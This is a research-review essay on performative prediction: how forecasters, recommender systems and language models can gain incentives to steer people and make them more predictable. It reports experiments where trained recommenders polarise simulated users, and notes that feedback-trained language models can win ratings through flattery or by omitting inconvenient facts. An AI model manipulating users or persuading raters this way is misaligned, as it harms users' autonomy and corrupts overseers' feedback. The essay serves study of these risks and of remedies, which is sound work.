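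An AI system may even lower its prediction error by publishing forecasts that it knows to be wrong. Tsoy and colleagues give the example of a drug with a placebo effect, which works better when people expect it to. Suppose the cure rate is a weighted average of 70% and the forecast published by the drug's maker, with a weight of one quarter on the forecast. If the company publishes 70%, the forecast is correct and its expected squared error is 0.21. If it publishes 80%, the cure rate rises to 72.5% and the error falls to 0.205. The forecast is now slightly too high, but whether each patient recovers is less uncertain. If the weight on the forecast is 0.4, the error is lowest, at 0.18, when the company publishes 100%, even though only 82% of patients recover.

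More patients recover, which is good. But anyone who uses the published figure to choose between drugs will be misled about this one.

Influence can also make people harder to predict. When a navigation app forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. In the model that Tsoy and colleagues use, if drivers have time to adapt to each forecast, this feedback moves traffic on two alternative roads towards an even split, where the quieter road is hardest to predict. A provider that minimises its error will bias its forecasts to weaken this effect, but the outcome is still less certain than it would be without any influence. These results assume that people respond in direct proportion to the forecast. The preference for less uncertain outcomes should hold more generally, because the split between forecast error and noise applies to many other kinds of outcome.

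### Learning and steering

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where someone who says "I apologize" performs an apology rather than describing one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In the drug example, that forecast is 70%.

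*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A prediction that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge may instead lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

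The hospital wants that second forecast to be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of American school districts that forecast which pupils will not graduate so that they can help them. These districts also want their forecasts to be wrong. Suppose help would raise a pupil's chance of graduating from 30% to 60%. The noise in the outcome would rise from 0.21 to 0.24, so even a forecaster who knew about the help would find the pupil harder to predict. If accuracy were the only goal, it would be better not to help the pupil.

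Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In their framework, putting a model θ into use produces a distribution of data *D*(θ), which may differ from the distribution that the model learned from. The quantity to minimise, the performative risk, is the model's expected loss on the data that it itself brings about. If φ is the model in use now, the performative risk of a new model θ is

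Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first and last terms cancel, so this only splits the total into parts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude from it that there are "two ways to be good at prediction". One is learning, which means predicting people well as they are and corresponds to Risk(θ, *D*(φ)), and the other is steering, which means changing people so that the model predicts them better and corresponds to the part in brackets.

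The drug company has been publishing a forecast of 70% and is considering 80%. Measured against the present cure rate, the new forecast would raise the loss from 0.21 to 0.22, so the company would do slightly worse at learning. But publishing it would also steer the cure rate, which lowers the loss by 0.015, to 0.205.

A firm that only learns would not keep publishing 80%. After publishing 80% and seeing 72.5%, it would publish 72.5%, see about 70.6%, and soon be back at 70%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges in this way if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. The model it reaches is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data this model produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the firm never sees data that would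 give it a reason to doubt them. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss after people have responded to it, and it may not be stable. In the example, the optimal model is the forecast of 80%.

Retraining can change people as a side effect, but the firm isn't choosing its model for that effect. To find the optimal model, the firm has to know how people would respond to models it hasn't used yet, which requires experiments, A/B tests or a good theory of their reactions.

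*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) points out that when the data describe people, searching for the optimal model amounts to getting them to behave in ways that are easy to classify. That may not be best for them, though it can sometimes suit both sides. In the insurer's case, notifications steered people's behavior while the forecasts stayed fixed. Here the model in use influences behavior itself, because people react to it or to decisions that depend on it.

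### How much a firm can steer

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) suggests that a video platform could steer its creators as well as its viewers. If the platform rewards creators for consistency, each new video's popularity becomes easier to forecast. How well this works depends on how strongly creators respond, and the paper proposes a way to measure that response.

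Take every change that a firm could make to its algorithm. For each one, work out how differently each person would behave, and average over everybody. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages:

*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, *z_f*(*u*) is what *u* would do if the firm made change *f*, "dist" is some measure of the difference, and "sup" means the largest value. If a platform could make only three changes, which would alter people's viewing of political videos by an average of 2, 5 and 9 minutes a day, its power over that viewing is 9 minutes a day. The figure depends on which behaviour one measures, since a firm might have great power over what people watch and almost none over how they vote.

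Hardt and colleagues prove that if a firm only learns from past data, its performative risk is at most 4*LP* higher than it would be with the best possible steering, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change and *P* is the firm's performative power. A firm with no performative power therefore has nothing to gain by steering. A firm with a lot of it won't necessarily gain either, since it might be able to move people a long way without making them easier to predict, as with the traffic forecasts.

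Competition can take away the power to influence people. In the simplest version of the argument, a lender accepts everyone whose score is above a cut-off, and applicants raise their scores if the loan is worth the effort. A lender with no rivals can make applicants put in as much effort as the loan is worth to them. Its power is greatest if it can set a separate rule for each person, and smaller if applicants have a decent alternative.

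If a second lender offers identical loans, applicants go to whichever lender has the lower cut-off, so the two undercut each other until both are at the lowest cut-off that doesn't lose money. If one then raises its cut-off, applicants use the other and carry on as before. It can't lower its cut-off either, because the model excludes lending rules that make a loss. Neither lender can change what anybody does, so each has a performative power of exactly zero. This resembles a result in economics that price competition between two sellers of identical goods is enough to eliminate profits.

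Applicants still adjust to the cut-off that both lenders use, however, even though neither lender can shift it alone. In a related model in the same paper, firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. The result of zero power also assumes that the services are perfect substitutes, that people can switch freely between them, and that only a single score matters. A social network is a poor substitute for the one that all of a person's friends use, and platforms personalise feeds heavily, which increases power in this model. Zero power is therefore probably best read as a limiting case that large platforms are some way from.

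*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used a randomised experiment with a browser extension to measure how far a search engine can redirect web traffic by rearranging its results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently ranking the top result lower could distort the traffic to it by as much as 66%. They combine this with assumed figures for Google's share of a shopping site's referrals and for how often the site ranks in the top two, and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. That is a lot of power over where people click, but it doesn't show that their habits have become more regular.

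### Clicks and accuracy

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm wants a small prediction error, but a company running a social media feed usually wants clicks. Hardt and colleagues note that learning and steering are both possible for any objective, but what is worth steering people towards depends on the objective.

The feed in the earlier example shows one item at a time, about either football or gardening. It has each user's probability of clicking on each kind of item, but no information about their mood, and it always shows the kind they are more likely to click on.

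| User | Clicks per item shown | Expected squared error in forecasting the click |
|---|---|---|
| Never clicks | 0 | 0 |
| Would click on exactly one of the two kinds, each equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Would click on exactly one of the two kinds, football 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Would click on either kind 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A user who never clicks is no use to this feed but would be ideal for one scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Such a feed could score very well by showing everybody things that nobody wants, without changing the users. It would also gain nothing by showing the football fan football rather than gardening. He clicks on gardening 10% of the time, and a 10% chance is as easy to forecast as a 90% chance.

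Raising a user's chance of clicking increases the expected prediction error when that chance is below one half and reduces it when the chance is above one half. For example, raising the chance from 30% to 50% brings in two thirds more clicks but increases the error from 0.21 to 0.25. Lowering it to 10% reduces the error to 0.09 but loses most of the clicks. People click on most advertisements far less than half the time, so an advertiser that gets more clicks will normally find each user's response a little harder to predict.

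The user who clicks on either kind of item 90% of the time is a problem for the argument that chasing clicks narrows people's tastes. The feed gets 0.9 clicks per item from him, the same as from the football fan, but he has no clearer preference between the two kinds than the user whose mood is a coin toss. If he had to pick between one of each, he might choose either. He may well be a more valuable customer than the football fan, because the feed can show him whichever item an advertiser is paying for.

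In the coin-toss case, sharpening a preference looked like the only way to gain clicks because the user always wanted exactly one of the two kinds of item. Without that restriction, a feed can also gain clicks by getting people to want more of everything, for example with more tempting headlines. Russell's claim about predictability therefore also assumes that narrowing people's tastes is at least sometimes easier or more profitable than increasing their appetite. A high click rate on football doesn't show which has happened, since a football fan and someone who clicks on everything would both produce it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to show both of them something else, such as gardening.

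## Which training methods lead a system to use its influence

A system that could gain by influencing people may still never learn to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough training and a large enough model, and *hidden* if it would not. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

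Suppose a news site scores its program on how accurately it predicts what visitors will click on. Visitors who read only about football are easier to predict than visitors with broad tastes, so the scoring creates an incentive to drive the second group away. That incentive stays hidden if training never connects today's articles with who visits tomorrow. If training does connect them, the incentive is revealed, but the program still doesn't pursue it if it can't work out which articles put people off.

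The paper's title refers to changes that a system's outputs cause in its input data. Some of these changes are the system's purpose, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake. Krueger and colleagues worry about engineers who depend on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists. A change to the training procedure can then reveal the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

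### Two small tests

To find out which procedures reveal incentives, Krueger and colleagues built a simple prediction problem. At each step, the program guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the program's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

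The intended solution is to guess zero for both numbers, which gives an expected squared error of σ² + 1 per step. If the program instead always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number, it adds 0.25 to its error on that number, but the first number stops varying, so the total is about 1.25. This lowers the error only if σ² is above 0.25. For example, the error falls from 2 to 1.25 when σ² is 1, but rises from 1.2 to 1.25 when σ² is 0.2.

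Using influence also benefits only a learner that counts later steps, because the learner does worse at first and benefits one step later. With a discount factor of γ, the learner gains overall if γσ² is more than 0.25, so a myopic learner (γ = 0) never gains overall.

Ordinary training passed the test. It used gradient descent, which adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For the second number, that direction is towards zero on average. The error on the first number falls a step later, and gradient descent doesn't link that drop to the earlier guess.

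Population-based training often failed. It trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. Some copy will happen to guess above 0.5 for the second number. Its error on the first number then drops, so it is likely to score well and be copied. Every copy still learns myopically between selections, but selection favours copies that have made their own later predictions easier. Failures were more common when selection happened often and in large populations, where a lucky copy is more likely to turn up.

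Krueger and colleagues found much the same with reinforcement learning. In their other test, a learner repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the next reward by a whole point, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward should count and the learner should defect. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances, like the feed that showed an unfamiliar article for a day to start a habit. The learner defected under plain training but often cooperated under population-based training.

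Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes failed even without a population. It mostly cooperated in 3 of the 5 runs that the paper shows in detail, and in 10 of 30 overall. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes straight after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. This makes its estimate of the value of cooperating too high. But these failures occurred only when the researchers started the learner with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, the learner always ended up defecting.

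Setting the discount factor to zero is not enough to make a learner myopic, because the rest of the training procedure, including how engineers choose between versions of the program, can still make later results count.

### A simulated news site

Both tests are deliberately artificial, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would click on, and its predictions determined which article went at the top of the page. Seeing an article there increased that type of reader's interest in similar articles. Readers of that type also came back more or less often, depending on how much they liked what they saw.

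The readers changed under ordinary training too, because the researchers had built the change into the simulation. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, the mix of readers changed faster, and the readers' interests changed both faster and more overall.

When the researchers compared programs of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Below that level, it caused less. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. If so, today's systems would be a poor guide to how better ones will behave. But the causation may partly run the other way, since readers who have become more alike are easier to predict, which would raise a program's accuracy.

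After a few hundred steps, nearly all the visitors were usually of a single type. This can happen without any individual changing, because readers of other types can stop coming. A platform's users could therefore become more predictable as a group even if no individual did. The results also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than the readers' interests, which may not be true of a real site.

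Companies do something similar to population-based training when they run A/B tests and keep the winner, so the simulation supports Russell's concession that a supervised learner may need A/B tests before it has the effect he describes. How a company assigns users to the versions probably matters. If each version keeps the same users for a month, a version that has made its users easier to predict scores better as a result. If the company reshuffles the users every day, the more predictable users raise every version's score, and the test is less likely to favour the version that changed them.

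### Finding an incentive on a diagram

It is possible to look for an incentive before training anything. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which show a decision, a reward and the other things that matter, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. One of their examples is a feed that earns its reward from clicks, which they drew to represent Russell's claim. In simplified form, it has two routes to the reward:

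- posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

The direct route is unobjectionable, since the feed is meant to show people posts they like. The other route creates a possible incentive to change the user's opinions. For example, Carey and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

They call this a control incentive. Later papers call it an *instrumental control incentive* because the system gains from influencing the opinions only as a means to more clicks. To test for this incentive, we keep the posts the same but give the user the opinions that a different choice of posts would have produced. The feed has the incentive if, under every policy that is best for it, this would change the expected number of clicks in at least one situation.

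Carey and colleagues prove that a system making a single decision can have a control incentive on something only if the decision can affect that thing and that thing can affect the reward. For example, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online may have an incentive to control attendance, which affects test results. He has no incentive to control student illness, which also affects the results, because his decision doesn't affect it.

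The chain shows only that an incentive is possible. A feed might be able to turn gardeners into football fans, but it would gain nothing if they clicked as often as before. The diagram also depends on how someone chose to draw it. Carroll and colleagues warn in their paper on manipulation that it is often unclear what the separate items should be, because there is no clear boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences.

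A program doesn't have to represent opinions to have an incentive to change them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The program has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interest affects her clicks even if the program has no variable for it, so a program that learns by trial and error can find sequences of articles that get more clicks without representing how those articles affect the reader.

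### Telling deliberate influence from side effects

A feed that shows someone football every day may make them like football more, even if its training gave it no incentive to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes distinguishing this from goal-directed influence by asking whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently.

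A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. The trained program usually follows fixed rules and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced different rules in a different environment, so the goal-directedness is largely in the training.

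Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the same idea to recommenders. They say a program exploits its influence if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can remove that effect in a simulation, but nobody can remove it on a real platform, so this kind of influence is hard to prove from outside.

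A program that plans might pass the test for agency even after its training has finished. Kenton and colleagues note that people count as agents partly because they will adapt if told that their actions now have different consequences. A language model that changed its plan when told how users respond would seem to pass for the same reason, so looking only at its training could miss some of its reasons to influence people.

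### Recommenders that change simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea on a recommender that shows a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender is rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each time the recommender shows this user an article from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on findings that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

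The recommender was trained with Q-learning. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same pattern with several users who weren't part of its training.

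Lost clicks are easier to recover early, when more articles are still to come. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces clicks by 0.3 on average. If 20 left-wing articles remain, the switch increases total clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. If only two remain, it would have to raise the chance by more than 15 points.

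A centrist user served as a rough control. The program could do little to change this user's preferences, and it recommended what the user already liked. The odd sequence it used on the other users is therefore unlikely to have been an accident of training.

Yet the program gained little from all this. A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks, got similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept settling on the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one was almost as good. It also means that a modest cost attached to influencing users might have been enough to change the result. (The crude alternative wasn't entirely harmless, since a few of its random picks would have polarised users as well.)

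Polarising the strongly left-wing user doesn't necessarily make their clicks more predictable, because a click is hardest to predict when its probability is 50%. Raising the probability of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to the maximum of 75% would lower the noise from 0.24 to 0.19, but raising it only to 50% would increase the noise to 0.25.

A 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues comes closer to Russell's claim. It represents each user's tastes as a direction, like a point on a compass, and users choose less randomly when their tastes are near either of two particular directions. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose less randomly, so it gains if their tastes move closer to one of those two directions. Users also tend to adopt tastes that they expect the feed to serve well.

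The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and another to maximise it one step at a time. The first moved users' tastes a long way from where they started and made those tastes cluster together. The second had the same effect but to a much smaller degree. When no recommender chose the content, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in a different direction.

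This clearly shows that reinforcement learning can find and use an incentive to make people more predictable. It doesn't show whether that incentive exists with real people, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately included it. They acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the recommender would act on it.

### Language models

Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of existing documents. A causal influence diagram of this training has no arrow from the model's prediction to the text that follows, because somebody wrote that text before training began. Krueger and colleagues classify supervised learning on such data as free from incentives to change the data. In this respect, predicting fixed text is safer than making predictions on their simulated news site, where the program's predictions helped determine who came back.

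Later training data will include text written by earlier models and by people they influenced, but gradient descent does not reward an earlier model for making that text easier to predict. A developer could add that reward by repeatedly keeping the models that did best on text they had helped to shape, as population-based training did in the tests.

A model trained on fixed text can still learn to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues point out that the internet contains plenty of manipulation, and a model that learns to imitate the internet will learn this too. The model can then influence people in ways it might later be rewarded for.

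Developers usually then train the model on human feedback. In the standard version, people compare several answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that the rater judges an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore score well by persuading the rater, for instance with flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient facts. This influence happens within a single step, so making the model myopic wouldn't remove it.

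Reinforcement learning over whole conversations may also give a model an incentive to influence the user early on, if the reward counts later messages or the user's final rating. An early reply can affect what the user believes or feels, which affects what they write next and how satisfied they are at the end. Similarly, a recommender can choose one article to prepare its reader for the next. Researchers have tested this danger directly by training language models on user feedback.

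A model trained on simulated users learns what works on the simulation, which may not work on people. If each conversation is scored separately, training doesn't reward the model for building habits in users that would raise its score in next month's conversations. Training would reward this if the model's score also depended on whether users keep coming back.

None of these rewards requires users to become more predictable in the strict sense. A chatbot rewarded for user approval benefits when users approve easily, whatever the topic. Such users are more like a restaurant customer who always takes the waiter's recommendation than one who always orders soup.

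### Shorter horizons and swapped environments

In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to influence people from merely hiding it. Engineers can try to remove the incentive by changing what the system can do or what it is rewarded for. They can also try to hide it by training the system as if some of its effects on people did not exist, but a hidden incentive can come back when somebody changes the training.

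One way to hide incentives from a system is to give it a short horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show why this can help with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if an AI system kept showing them to him. Bob would give the first one a reward of −100 and each later one +100, so the system gains nothing by converting him over two steps but does gain over three. They also prove, for a simplified setting where influence is permanent, that a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to influence a person who would give higher average rewards afterward.

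But a short horizon can also strengthen a system's incentive to influence people, because it leaves out later harm. Clickbait gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. A recommender with a short horizon will keep serving it, while one with a longer horizon may stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

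Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping. It rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that improves its surroundings soon has to leave them to another learner. This worked well in small tests, although learners in the smallest populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection happened at every step.

In the simulated news site, context swapping failed to reduce the change in readers. The copies of the site had diverged, so predictions that suited one copy's readers no longer suited another's. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hampered learning. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to arrange on a social network, where people in different groups talk to each other.

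### Rewarding clicks that the original user would have made

The feed has an incentive to change a user's opinions because those opinions affect its reward. Carey and colleagues suggest removing this link by rewarding the feed for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of the user's initial opinions. If the feed turned a gardener into a football fan, it would still be rewarded for articles the gardener would have liked, so it would gain nothing from the change.

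The model's predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts, or they will restore the incentive to influence users. Carey and colleagues propose training the model on people who have seen only one post, or building it so that each post has no effect on responses to the next. The feed would still influence its users as a side effect, but its training would not reward pushing them in any particular direction. The company would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the feed by their actual clicks, since that could bring the incentive back.

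Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this remedy unresolved. Someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would want more political articles, but the feed would keep choosing articles to suit her old interests. To update the model fairly, the company would have to separate changes that the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

It may also be impossible to recover people's original preferences from their behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies a user who learns by experience which of several options is best but misperceives some of the results. Suppose half of one source's articles are good, and a reader mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good, so that 70% seem good to him. On average, he would make exactly the same choices as an unbiased reader of a source whose articles really are good 70% of the time, however long anyone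 watched. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the choices can tell these two readers apart better than guessing.

The proof covers only a fixed bias and a particular model of how people learn. A system can sometimes detect confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, by deliberately making an option fail several times in a row, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. But causing these failures is itself a way of influencing people, and the test can fail to expose a fixed bias.

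### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty on preference shifts in their 2022 simulation. They added two terms to the recommender's reward, each measuring how engaging the user would have found the same content with different tastes. One term uses the user's initial tastes. The other uses the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation of having no recommender. The table shows the total engagement with each recommender's content, judged by each set of tastes.

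| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender did best when judged by users' tastes at the time and worst on the other two measures. Users enjoyed the content, but they would not have enjoyed it with the tastes they had at the start. With the penalty, the recommender did much better on the other two measures.

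The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, and it left the far-sighted recommender with less engagement than the simple myopic one. A company that adopted reinforcement learning to increase engagement would have little commercial reason to accept that loss. The penalised myopic recommender kept more of the engagement but protected the users' original tastes less well.

These figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have to learn this from its records, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on 7,500 simulated interaction histories, each ten steps long, and used it in place of the true rules. The penalty still worked. The learned model got some scores badly wrong but ranked the recommenders in the right order. The method still required rough knowledge of how users choose between items given their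 tastes, and real people's tastes may change in ways that are much harder to learn.

The penalty would also discourage changes people would welcome. A recommender would lose reward for introducing somebody to a kind of music she came to love, if she would not have found it by chance.

### Which preferences should count

The remedies all depend on a view about which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight such views and found that each either encourages influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be practical.

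Rewarding a system by what people want at each moment gives it an incentive to convert a user to conspiracy theories if the user would then approve more of its output. Rewarding it by what people want at the end is worse, because any objections they had earlier are ignored. Standard training of language models on human feedback resembles this second method, since raters judge an answer after it has already affected them.

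Rewarding a system by people's original preferences can stop those preferences from changing, even though the method is meant to protect people from influence. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by his original preferences is to keep him one, and to win him back if he loses interest. Bob's tastes would then vary less than they would have without the system, which would make him more predictable.

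Original preferences can also favour changing someone. The paper's example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. By his original preferences, an AI assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Three of the other answers require judging which influences are acceptable or comparing people with how they would have changed without the system. Forbidding any departure from that course would stop a system from converting Bob, but it would also stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job. Treating one set of preferences as correct works only if somebody chooses that set well. Myopic reward still leaves some incentives to influence people, as in the clickbait example.

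The most cautious proposal allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to inaction. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer disagree about conspiracy theories, so the only policy that qualifies for him is inaction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that if no action meets this standard, developers should ask whether to build the system.

The researchers used tiny, invented examples, which show that each answer can go wrong but not how often. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways the friends find acceptable, without having settled which of those wishes should count.

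## Agents trained to keep other agents stable

Some researchers have rewarded AI systems directly for keeping their surroundings, or another agent's behaviour, steady. Because the reward was for steadiness, these experiments can't show that a system would pursue it when rewarded for something else. But they show whether a system can learn to make others steadier, and when doing so helps with the rest of its task.

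### A reward for familiar states

Most earlier research on agents without an outside goal rewarded them for seeking novelty. In *SMiRL* (short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) instead rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. They noted that living things work hard to keep their conditions steady, as people do when they build houses to keep out the weather, and asked whether the same motive could teach an artificial agent useful skills.

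The agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has been in since the start of an episode, such as one game of Tetris. Its reward for reaching a new state *s* is

*r* = ln *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model gave to *s* beforehand. Suppose an agent has spent eight steps indoors and two outdoors, and its model uses these proportions. Another step indoors earns ln 0.8 = −0.22, and a step outdoors earns ln 0.2 = −1.61. The agent then updates the model, so each step indoors makes the next one more rewarding. It also has access to the model's current settings, which lets it learn to act now in ways that make later states more familiar.

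In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent learned to clear rows without ever receiving points for it. By the end of training it played without dying, about as well as an agent trained directly on survival. Novelty-seeking agents built more and more varied piles of blocks and lost. The surprise-minimising agent also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

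Another test put the agent in a maze with enemies chasing it. A safe room lay behind doors that moved from one episode to the next. The agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later, although it discovered the room only when given an extra reward for exploring. A surprise minimiser can therefore learn to accept a temporary rise in surprise, such as the one that may follow when someone takes up a new habit.

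The method needs an environment that becomes disorderly by itself. In many Atari games little happens unless the player acts, so an agent can avoid surprise by doing almost nothing. Berseth and colleagues compared environments by measuring the entropy of the states that different agents visited. Relative to an agent acting at random, their agent's entropy was 11.9 lower in Tetris and 2.9 lower in the Atari game Berzerk. A novelty-seeking agent's was 1.5 higher in Tetris and 17.2 higher in Berzerk. Tetris produces much more disorder for an agent to remove than Berzerk does.

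People keep doing unexpected things whether or not a system acts, so in this respect they are more like Tetris. But a surprise minimiser has a reason to make people more predictable only if its state includes their behaviour. The designer chooses what the state includes, and Berseth and colleagues stress that this choice strongly affects what the agent does.

### The dark room

An agent trained to minimize surprise could also find a dark, empty room and stay there. If that is usually easier than controlling its surroundings, a system that could not predict people well would avoid them rather than make them more predictable.

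AI agents do behave this way in some settings. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to minimise surprise. It learned to stand still in a maze where nothing else moved. In a similar small world full of randomly moving butterflies, it learned to catch them, which stopped them from changing the scene.

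The objection is older than these experiments. Critics first raised it against the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimise their long-term surprise, which is called active inference when applied to behaviour. The standard reply, set out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. Suppose a woman expects an ordinary day with a probability of 50% and a day in total darkness with a probability of 1%. Measured as −ln *p*, the ordinary day has a surprise of 0.7 and the dark day 4.6, even if nothing happens in the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find a dark room unexpected.

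Sun and Firestone (2020) object that people dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity, and that it is hard to see all of this as a way to reduce surprise in the long run. In their reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark treat goals as predictions that an agent holds with great confidence. Some of these predictions, such as those about the state of the body, are innate, and people pick up others from habit or from those around them. A hungry man, for example, predicts that he will be fed and acts to make it true. This answers the objection, but most of the explanation then depends on where the predictions come from.

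Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will be curious, and that curiosity will lead it out of the room. But Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote that letter with Seth, had doubts about the mathematics behind it. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), they worked out what they consider the natural way to extend the theory to future events, and found that it discourages exploration. The quantity that makes agents curious is therefore not the same as future surprise.

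The reply about expectations doesn't work for SMiRL either. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that the reply relies on built-in preferences, and SMiRL's reward has none. The agent learns what to expect from its own recent experience, so if it stays in a dark room, it soon expects darkness.

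But a designer can supply the missing preferences. Berseth and colleagues started one agent's model with a picture of a Tetris board they wanted, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. In principle, someone could start a model with records of how a group of people behaved last year, and the agent would earn reward for keeping them behaving that way.

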